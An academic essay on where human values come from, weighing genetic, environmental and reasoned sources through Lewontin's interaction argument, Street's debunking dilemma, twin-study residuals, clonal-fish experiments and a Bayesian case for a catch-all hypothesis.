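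A belief may also have two causes, either of which would have been enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination. FitzPatrick's example is the belief that parents have a special duty to care for their children. Natural selection has probably given parents strong feelings that would lead them to it. But parents can also see good reasons for the belief, and he thinks those reasons ought to move them even if they had no such feelings. Parents can also use reasoning to decide when not to follow the feelings. A headteacher may badly want to give her own son the last place at the school and still conclude that another child has a better claim to it.

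It is hard to check whether parental care is overdetermined, because in ordinary families the feelings and the reasons for it occur together. Cases where one is missing are more informative. A mother with postnatal depression may feel nothing for her baby for weeks but still look after him because she believes she owes it to him. If she does so reliably, that belief can be enough without the feeling, though the belief itself could have come from her upbringing.

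### Bricks and mortar

In overdetermination, either cause is enough. In other cases, neither cause has any effect without the other. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other makes the mortar, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of brick and mortar.

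To see what this means for values, suppose that researchers score how much people value helping strangers. Gene G makes a child unusually sensitive to other people's pleasure. Environment E is a childhood among adults who often take the child along when they help someone. (No real value is likely to depend on a single gene in this way.)

| | E absent | E present |
|---|---|---|
| **G absent** | 10 | 10 |
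| **G present** | 10 | 30 |

A woman who scores 30 would have scored 10 without the gene, and also 10 without the environment. It therefore makes no sense to ask how many of the extra 20 points came from her genes.

Researchers usually ask instead how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. This question has an answer, but it depends on how common E is. In the next table, half the population has G, and E is equally common among people with and without G. "Interaction" is the part of the variance associated with the combination of G and E, beyond what each accounts for separately.

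| Share of people with E | Average score | Variance | Due to genes | Due to environment | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 10% | 11 | 19 | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 15 | 75 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 19 | 99 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| All | 20 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, people with G average 20, because half of them score 30 and half score 10. People without G average 10. Each group's average is 5 points from the overall average of 15, so genes account for a variance of 5² = 25, a third of the total of 75.

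Where nobody has E, everyone scores 10, so there is no variation for genes to explain. Genes explain all of the variation where everyone has E, although the gene works the same way in every row. One team could therefore report that genes explain 5% of the variation in one country while another team reports 82% in a different country, and both could be right.

Lewontin also concludes that removing a source of variation can increase the total. In the table, the variance rises from 75 to 100 when E spreads from half the population to all of it. He further concludes that a highly heritable trait may still be easy to change. In the last row, genes explain all the differences, but everyone would score 10 if E disappeared. Similarly, phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that causes severe brain damage in children who eat an ordinary diet, but it does little harm to those who start a special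 diet soon after birth.

None of this shows that values actually depend on genes and surroundings in this way. If G and E each added 10 points regardless of the other, researchers could measure each effect separately. Lewontin concedes that nobody can properly measure how genes and surroundings combine in people, because that would require raising the same genotype in many environments. He relies on experiments with fruit flies, in which the genetic types whose larvae survived best at one temperature were often not the best at another. For people the evidence is only indirect, such as the finding that genes had more influence on adolescents' interest in politics in wealthier families.

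Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between statistical effects and measurable factors. This difference matters because the gene and the environment are already known in the tables above, whereas a researcher starts from people's scores and has to work out which genes and experiences influenced them.

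When identical twins who grew up together differ in their values by more than measurement error, genes cannot be the whole explanation, whether or not genes and surroundings interact. Lewontin's claim that simply dividing variance into genetic and environmental parts is useless therefore seems too strong.

### Simplicity, triviality and ultimate causes

A mixed account explains the evidence better than the single-source accounts do. A single source would be simpler, but simplicity is a good reason to prefer one account over another only when both explain the evidence equally well. The single-source accounts also contradict each other and are about equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to choose one of them over the others.

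A preference for simplicity can also mislead researchers. When Uzefovsky and colleagues simplified their model by dropping the shared environment, the estimated genetic share of self-enhancement rose, but this did not show that the shared environment had no effect. Still, people who favor mixed accounts should take the objection seriously for particular values, because adding a cause nearly always makes an explanation fit a little better. Each cause therefore needs its own evidence.

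Another objection is that "everything interacts" is trivial, because every trait needs both genes and an environment. A person without genes or without food would have no values. A mixed account that said only this would not be worth defending. But interaction can mean something more specific. *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) identifies two concepts of it at the beginning of the field, one about how an individual develops and one about how to divide up the variation in a population. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the second, in which interaction means that a gene's effect differs from one environment to another. A claim of interaction in this sense can be false. If gene G added 10 points in every environment, everyone would still need genes and an environment, but the two would not interact.

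The third objection is that evolution produced the abilities to reason and learn, so it is the ultimate source of everything people get from them. This is true in one sense. But evolution also produced the abilities people use in physics, and natural selection does not explain why physicists believe in quarks. It may not explain some moral beliefs either, a possibility that FitzPatrick's distinction between the capacity for moral judgment and its content allows.

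What we want to explain also matters. Street notes that natural selection explains patterns in a population, such as why most people care about their relatives, but not why a particular person holds a particular value. If Ruth gives to a clinic and her brother doesn't, their shared, evolved ability to reason can't explain the difference.

### What a mixed account has to predict

A mixed account that names no causes in advance can fit almost any result. To be testable, it has to name at least two causes of a particular value and predict what happens when only one is present. Different claims would predict the following scores, on the same scale as before.

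| Claim | Neither cause | First cause only | Second cause only | Both causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first matters | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Each adds something | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Both are necessary | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The first and last columns are the same for every claim, so researchers can't tell which claim is true by studying people who have both causes or neither. They need to study people who have only one of the causes.

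In the trolley cases, for example, people are more reluctant to push a man off a footbridge than to divert the trolley. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes this to an evolved alarm at violence done with one's own hands. FitzPatrick suggests that people may also see a good reason not to use a man's death to save others, so either the alarm or the reason could be enough to produce the disapproval. He proposes a variation in which someone flips a switch that knocks the man off the bridge, which removes the physical violence but keeps the reason.

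Greene and colleagues reported a similar experiment in 2009. About 31% of participants accepted pushing the man, while about 60% accepted using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. If people objected only to using him, removing the push should have made little difference. But approval stayed well below the nine in ten who usually accept diverting the trolley. In a further experiment, physical force made no difference when the victim's death was only a side effect. The results don't exactly fit any row of the table. Using the man as a means seems to lower approval somewhat by itself, but physical force lowers it only when he is also used as a means. The experiments don't show whether people object to using him because of reasoning, training or another inherited reaction.

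A similar test of genes and upbringing could combine a twin study with a mentoring program. Researchers would offer mentors to a random half of a large group of families with twins. If a rise in prosociality required both a certain inherited temperament and a mentor, genetic differences should matter more among the children with mentors. If temperament and mentoring each added to prosociality independently, genetic differences should matter equally in both groups. If only genes mattered, offering mentors should not change the children's average prosociality score.

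### Street's dilemma

Whether evolution is the only source of values also matters to Street's main argument against moral realists. Her premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. She asks realists how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in, and argues that both possible answers are bad.

If natural selection shaped people's values without any relation to moral truth, those values would match the truth only by luck, so realists would have to conclude that most of people's values are probably mistaken. If realists say instead that selection favored ancestors who could recognize moral truths, Street replies that there is a better explanation. People who cared about their children protected them and so left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to care. She concludes that moral truths depend on people's attitudes.

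A mixed account does not refute this argument, because Street never says that evolution is the only influence on values. She also mentions culture, history and reflection. Her argument requires only that evolution's influence be large enough to put most values in doubt if it were a distortion. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary hypotheses behind arguments like hers are plausible. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects instead that only the causes at work in people today could cast doubt on their beliefs, not the evolutionary history behind those causes. Levy and Levy, in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, defend the relevance of evolution against him.

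If evolution's share turns out to be modest, attributing the rest to culture may not help the realist much. In Hayek's account, the custom of repaying debts spread because villages that had it prospered, which could have happened whether or not people ought to repay their debts. Street points out that the same dilemma arises for any cause with a large influence on values, provided that science can explain the influence better without mentioning moral truths. Dividing the influence between evolution and culture would then leave the realist facing the dilemma for both.

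Reasoning could do more to answer Street's argument against moral realism. FitzPatrick argues that it would fail if people reached enough of their moral beliefs by reflection and could tell which ones. Street claims that evolution has influenced the tools of reflection too, but FitzPatrick replies that she is assuming the pervasive influence that realists dispute. Street also argues that recognizing moral truths would take a specialized ability, which could no more arise by accident than the human eye could. FitzPatrick thinks that general reasoning and an evolved ability to think about what one ought to do would be enough.

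How much the dilemma weakens therefore depends on what reasoning contributes. If people only extend the concerns they already have, as Ruth did, the realist gains little, because consistent reasoning extends a mistaken concern just as easily as a correct one. The realist needs reasoning to correct the starting concerns or supply new ones. The experiments on moral argument neither show that it can do this nor rule it out.

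## Why leave room for influences nobody has identified?

A mixed account that includes genes, training and reasoning could still leave something out. Identical twins raised together share their genes, their parents and usually their school, yet they often grow up with different values, and researchers have had little success explaining why. People are also poor at noticing what influences them, and scientists have often failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own.

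### What twin studies leave over

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on how much they value tradition. By the twin equations, the other 55% of the variance comes from the non-shared environment, which includes measurement error. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, so that 20% of the variance in scores is error, real influences account for the remaining 35%. That 35% figure depends heavily on the reliability.

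| Reliability | Share of variance that is error | Real non-shared influences | Real non-shared influences as a share of real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.65 | 35% | 20% | 31% |

The bottom row may be closest to the truth for many questionnaires. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites earlier research in which people's answers about Schwartz's values correlated with their later answers at about 0.65. *Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 over one year. But some people's values do change in a year, so counting every changed answer as error makes the real influences look too small.

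Correcting for measurement error left little non-shared variance in authoritarianism but a good deal in German children's values. *Beyond culture and the family* found some non-shared contribution to every value in the twin studies it reviewed.

### The search for the causes

In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. They suggested birth order, relationships between siblings, unequal treatment by parents, and different friends and teachers. To show that unequal treatment is a cause, researchers have to show that parents treat their children differently, that these differences go with differences in how the children turn out, and that the link remains after allowing for genes. Otherwise parents may just be responding to a difficult child's inherited temperament. Identical twins are useful because genetic differences can't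 explain why a mother is stricter with one of them.

*Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, reports on a review of 43 studies that measured differences between siblings' environments. The non-shared environment accounted for at least half of the variance in how children turned out, but the measured differences typically accounted for less than 2%.

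Later work has improved little on this. In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2024) still puts the figure at 1% to 2% for psychopathology, which covers mental illness and behavior problems. In one study he describes, the parents of 4,000 pairs of twins rated many aspects of their children's environments from preschool to adolescence. Together, these ratings predicted 0.2% of the non-shared variance in the behavior problems that the twins reported at 21. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* likewise describes three decades of searching as largely unsuccessful.

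*Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* takes the opposite view of children's problem behavior. Plomin accepts that some studies find an effect of unequal parenting, but usually the same parent rated both their own parenting and the child's behavior. The effects are modest and disappear when different people do the ratings or when time passes between them. All of this research concerns behavior problems and mental health more than values, so the exact percentages may not apply to values.

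Plomin and Daniels had mentioned the "gloomy prospect" that the important causes might be accidents, illnesses and other events with no pattern. They set it aside because it would be a dead end for research. Turkheimer concluded that a broader version of it was true. He thinks even an event that happens to both siblings can affect them in different and unpredictable ways. If their parents divorce, one twin may decide that promises matter more than anything, while the other decides never to rely on one. The divorce would then have changed both twins' values, but a twin study would count its effect as non-shared.

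Dramatic events don't seem to explain much by themselves. Kenneth Kendler and Lisa Halberstadt interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. Only one pair attributed the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident. Plomin suggests that the non-shared environment may work like the genetics of common disorders, where thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. If each experience accounted for 0.1% of the variance in a value, it would take 350 unrelated experiences to make up the 35% in the example above, and a study that measured 20 of them would explain only 2%. The effects may also depend on one another, which would make them even harder to find.

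The low percentages don't show that the missing causes are strange. Even a program as effective as the one tested in the German mentoring trial would explain very little of the variance, so the measured experiences could still be important.

### Identical animals in identical tanks

Twins also differ in ways that may not come from any experience. The best evidence for this comes from animals, because experimenters can control both their genes and their surroundings.

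In 2013 Julia Freund and colleagues studied inbred mice that were nearly identical genetically and lived in the same enclosure. They reported that the mice came to differ in how much they explored, and that the differences grew with age. But some mice might have become bolder by dominating others.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, avoided this problem by using the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose daughters are genetic copies of their mothers. They put 31 newborns in separate compartments, where the fish could smell but not see one another, and gave them all the same food. At seven weeks old, each fish swam alone in an open tank four times, and the researchers recorded how far it went. Lasting differences between individual fish accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance. Fish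 that had spent their first one or four weeks in a group differed from one another about as much as those kept apart from birth. Bierbach and colleagues add that the clones varied roughly as much as non-clonal fish of a related species.

To find out when the differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, moved 26 newborn mollies into identical tanks and photographed them every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. Some fish were consistently faster than others on the first day and tended to be faster ten weeks later, and the differences widened as they grew. Neither their body size nor their mother explained this. Genetically identical fruit flies also differ, for example in whether they tend to turn left or right, according to *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical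 environments*.

One possible cause is chance in development. Cells make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, and nerve cells connect somewhat differently in every brain. Identical twins differ on average by about five mutations that arose early in development. *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* (Plomin and Kawakami, 2025) proposes that random processes inside the body are responsible for the non-shared influences on adults' cognitive abilities. Nobody has yet measured those processes and shown that they have this effect.

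The fish may also have had slightly different experiences in the hours between birth and their move to the tanks, as Laskowski and colleagues acknowledge. A slight difference in temperature or smell might be enough if its effects compound, as when a fish that swims a little more finds more food and then swims even more.

None of this is direct evidence about values, because a fish's swimming speed is not a value. We can't apply the percentages to people either, because the experimenters removed nearly all genetic and environmental differences, leaving little except chance to cause variation.

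The experiments do make it more plausible that chance differences in brain development influence human values. Suppose that Nora and Clara are identical twins, and that one such difference makes Nora slightly bolder. She talks to strangers more often, gets friendly answers, and grows up valuing novelty more than her sister does. If this happens, training produces much of the difference in their values, but neither training nor inherited genes would explain why the twins' training differed. Chance would be a further source of the difference. It wouldn't help to explain values that nearly everyone has, such as caring about family.

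### Causes that people don't notice

Asking Nora why she values novelty might not help, because people can be wrong about what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by talking about things such as the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

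People can even give reasons for moral positions they never took. In a 2012 experiment on what they call choice blindness, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people in Sweden fill in a survey on a clipboard. Some rated general moral principles, and others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed monitoring now appeared to favor it. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

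The arguments participants gave for the reversed answers cannot have been their reasons for the original ones, although some participants may have found it awkward to object, and a survey answer may not express a lasting value. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues reported that people who had accepted false answers about politics as their own shifted their attitudes toward those answers, and that the shift was still present a week later. If such changes can last longer, a misprinted form could leave someone with an opinion they sincerely attribute to careful thought.

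These experiments show that people overlook causes as ordinary as where an object lies on a table. Nobody can therefore complete a list of the sources of human values by interviewing people, including the twins in Kendler and Halberstadt's study. The experiments don't show that the overlooked causes are of an unfamiliar kind.

### A "none of these" entry

The theory of evidence offers another reason to leave room on the list. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony argued that when scientists divide their confidence among a set of hypotheses, they should reserve some for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the others is true.

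Suppose Nora has devoted herself to animal welfare and Clara has no interest in it. A researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the main cause of this difference was different friends, a 40% chance that it was a different teacher, and a 10% chance that it was neither. Interviews then turn up no difference in the twins' friends or teachers. Because people forget things, the researcher thinks there was a 10% chance of this result even if friends were the main cause, and the same chance if a teacher was.

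Using Bayes' theorem, the researcher multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that result if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the total. Before dividing, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for friends, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for a teacher, and 0.1 × *x* for the catch-all, where *x* is the chance of the same result if something else was the cause.

| Value of *x* | Probability, after the interviews, that something else was the cause |
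|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 47% |

Without the catch-all, the researcher would start with 56% for friends and 44% for a teacher, and would end with the same figures. Both hypotheses predicted the result equally badly, so the researcher would have no reason to shift confidence from one to the other, and the list would contain no other hypothesis to shift it to.

Nobody can say what *x* is, because it depends on what the other cause was. If it was a chance difference before birth, the twins could easily have had the same friends and teachers. If it was a year that one of them spent abroad, they probably had different ones. A researcher can therefore be sure that the catch-all belongs on the list without knowing how much a new result should raise or lower confidence in it.

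In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories also fit the earlier evidence well. One of his examples is Darwin, who tried to explain why children resemble their parents by supposing that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

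A defender of the usual list can answer that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments, so they are less likely to miss something important. An idea that nobody had thought of can also concern a familiar cause. Kin selection was new in 1964 and solved an old puzzle, but it was still a form of natural selection. Stanford's history is therefore a good reason to expect surprises about how genes, training and reasoning produce values, but a weaker reason to expect a source other than these three.

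### Candidates outside the usual three

One way to check for omissions is to try to list every source. Wei Dai's *Outline of Possible Sources of Values* includes gods, which few scientists would include. Wei Dai explained that the outline was meant to also cover people who feel strongly that they ought to value whatever God wants. A reader replied with a chart with separate entries for revelation and for values that emerge from needs such as food and safety. Many of these entries are places to look for one's values rather than causes of them. A belief about what God wants can cause a person to value something, but the usual explanation for that belief is upbringing.

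Tim Tyler's blog post *Where do human values come from?* (2011) ranks the causes of human values but gives no evidence for the ranking. He thinks values come mainly from genes and memes (ideas and customs that spread as people copy them). These need not be the person's own, since other people, and organisms living in the body, may redirect someone's values for their own benefit. His second cause is the brain's tendency to seek its own reward signals, as when people take drugs. His third is mistakes, such as traits that evolution left imperfect.

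Most of Tyler's entries are forms of the usual three. Being talked into something is training, and a badly adapted instinct is still inherited. Infection is different. *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that reproduces in cats, makes infected rats less afraid of the smell of cats, which presumably helps it get from rats to cats. It also infects a large share of people. But in 2016, Karen Sugden and colleagues compared infected and uninfected people in a New Zealand study of 837 adults and found little sign that the infection affected personality.

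Medicine provides better examples. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in learning from rewards. Daniel Weintraub led a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, in which 17% of those taking such drugs had problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 7% of the others. Many compulsive gamblers wish they could stop, so a compulsion may not be a value. Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain, is a clearer case. A man who has been considerate all his life may stop minding when his wife cries. He hasn't reasoned his way to indifference or learned it from anyone, and most cases don't run in families.

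Such illnesses affect few people, so they explain little of why healthy people differ. But they show that something other than the usual three sources can change a person's concerns.

### Does an unknown cause explain anything?

Leaving room for "something else" is meant to stop people from being too confident in the causes they have thought of, though it is not itself an explanation. Without it, the researcher studying Nora and Clara would have gone on crediting their friends and teachers.

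An explanation can sometimes be useful before anyone has identified the exact cause. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, almost two centuries before chemists identified vitamin C. "Something in lemons" was a true explanation of the cure, though an incomplete one. Allowing for unknown sources of values explains less, because nobody has found anything that shows where to look for them, as the lemons did for vitamin C.

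Leaving room for unidentified influences lends little support to any particular one, because all the unlisted possibilities share that room. This helps answer a more worrying objection, that people could attribute the unexplained 35% to anything they like. An astrologer, for example, might attribute it to the planets. But anyone who names a specific cause has to test its predictions, and astrology does badly at this. Twins are usually born within an hour of each other, so their birth charts are nearly the same and the planets should make them alike. That influence would appear as shared environment, which explains very little of the variation in most values.

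An unidentified influence can be a natural one. The residual, meaning the differences between people that no measured cause explains, certainly reflects friends nobody asked about, books that only one twin read, and moods on the day of the test. It also reflects people's own choices. Nora may care about animals because she decided one afternoon to visit a shelter. That decision was an ordinary event, and one can still ask what led to it. The residual neither supports nor rules out a soul or divine guidance.

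A residual of 35% could come entirely from ordinary training that only one twin received, so it doesn't mean there is a 35% chance that values have an unknown source. Unknown causes could also contribute to the genetic share, because a heritability estimate doesn't show how the genes have their effect.

### What should shrink the allowance

More accurate measurement would help first. If researchers combined people's answers with reports from friends and repeated the tests over several years, much of the residual might turn out to be measurement error.

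Researchers could also record many more experiences. Plomin mentions proposals to use wearable devices and people's online activity to capture thousands of small events as they happen. A computer will always find some pattern in that much data, so researchers would need to test whether patterns from one group of identical twins predict the differences between twins in another group. If they did, known kinds of experience would account for part of what is now unexplained.

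To test for chance in development, researchers could look for small differences between newborn identical twins and check whether these predict differences in their values 20 years later. If they did, and differences in the womb didn't explain them, chance would count as a known source of values instead of an unidentified one. Nobody could predict before birth which twin would be bolder, just as nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land even though the forces that move it are understood. Poor prediction alone therefore doesn't justify leaving a lot of room for unknown causes.

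Twin studies can't reveal an unknown cause of values if everyone shares that cause. The allowance for such causes should shrink if theories of biology and learning correctly predict what people value in societies nobody has studied yet. The allowance for unidentified influences should grow if researchers measure values almost without error, follow twins closely from birth, and still can't say even in general terms what made the twins' values differ.
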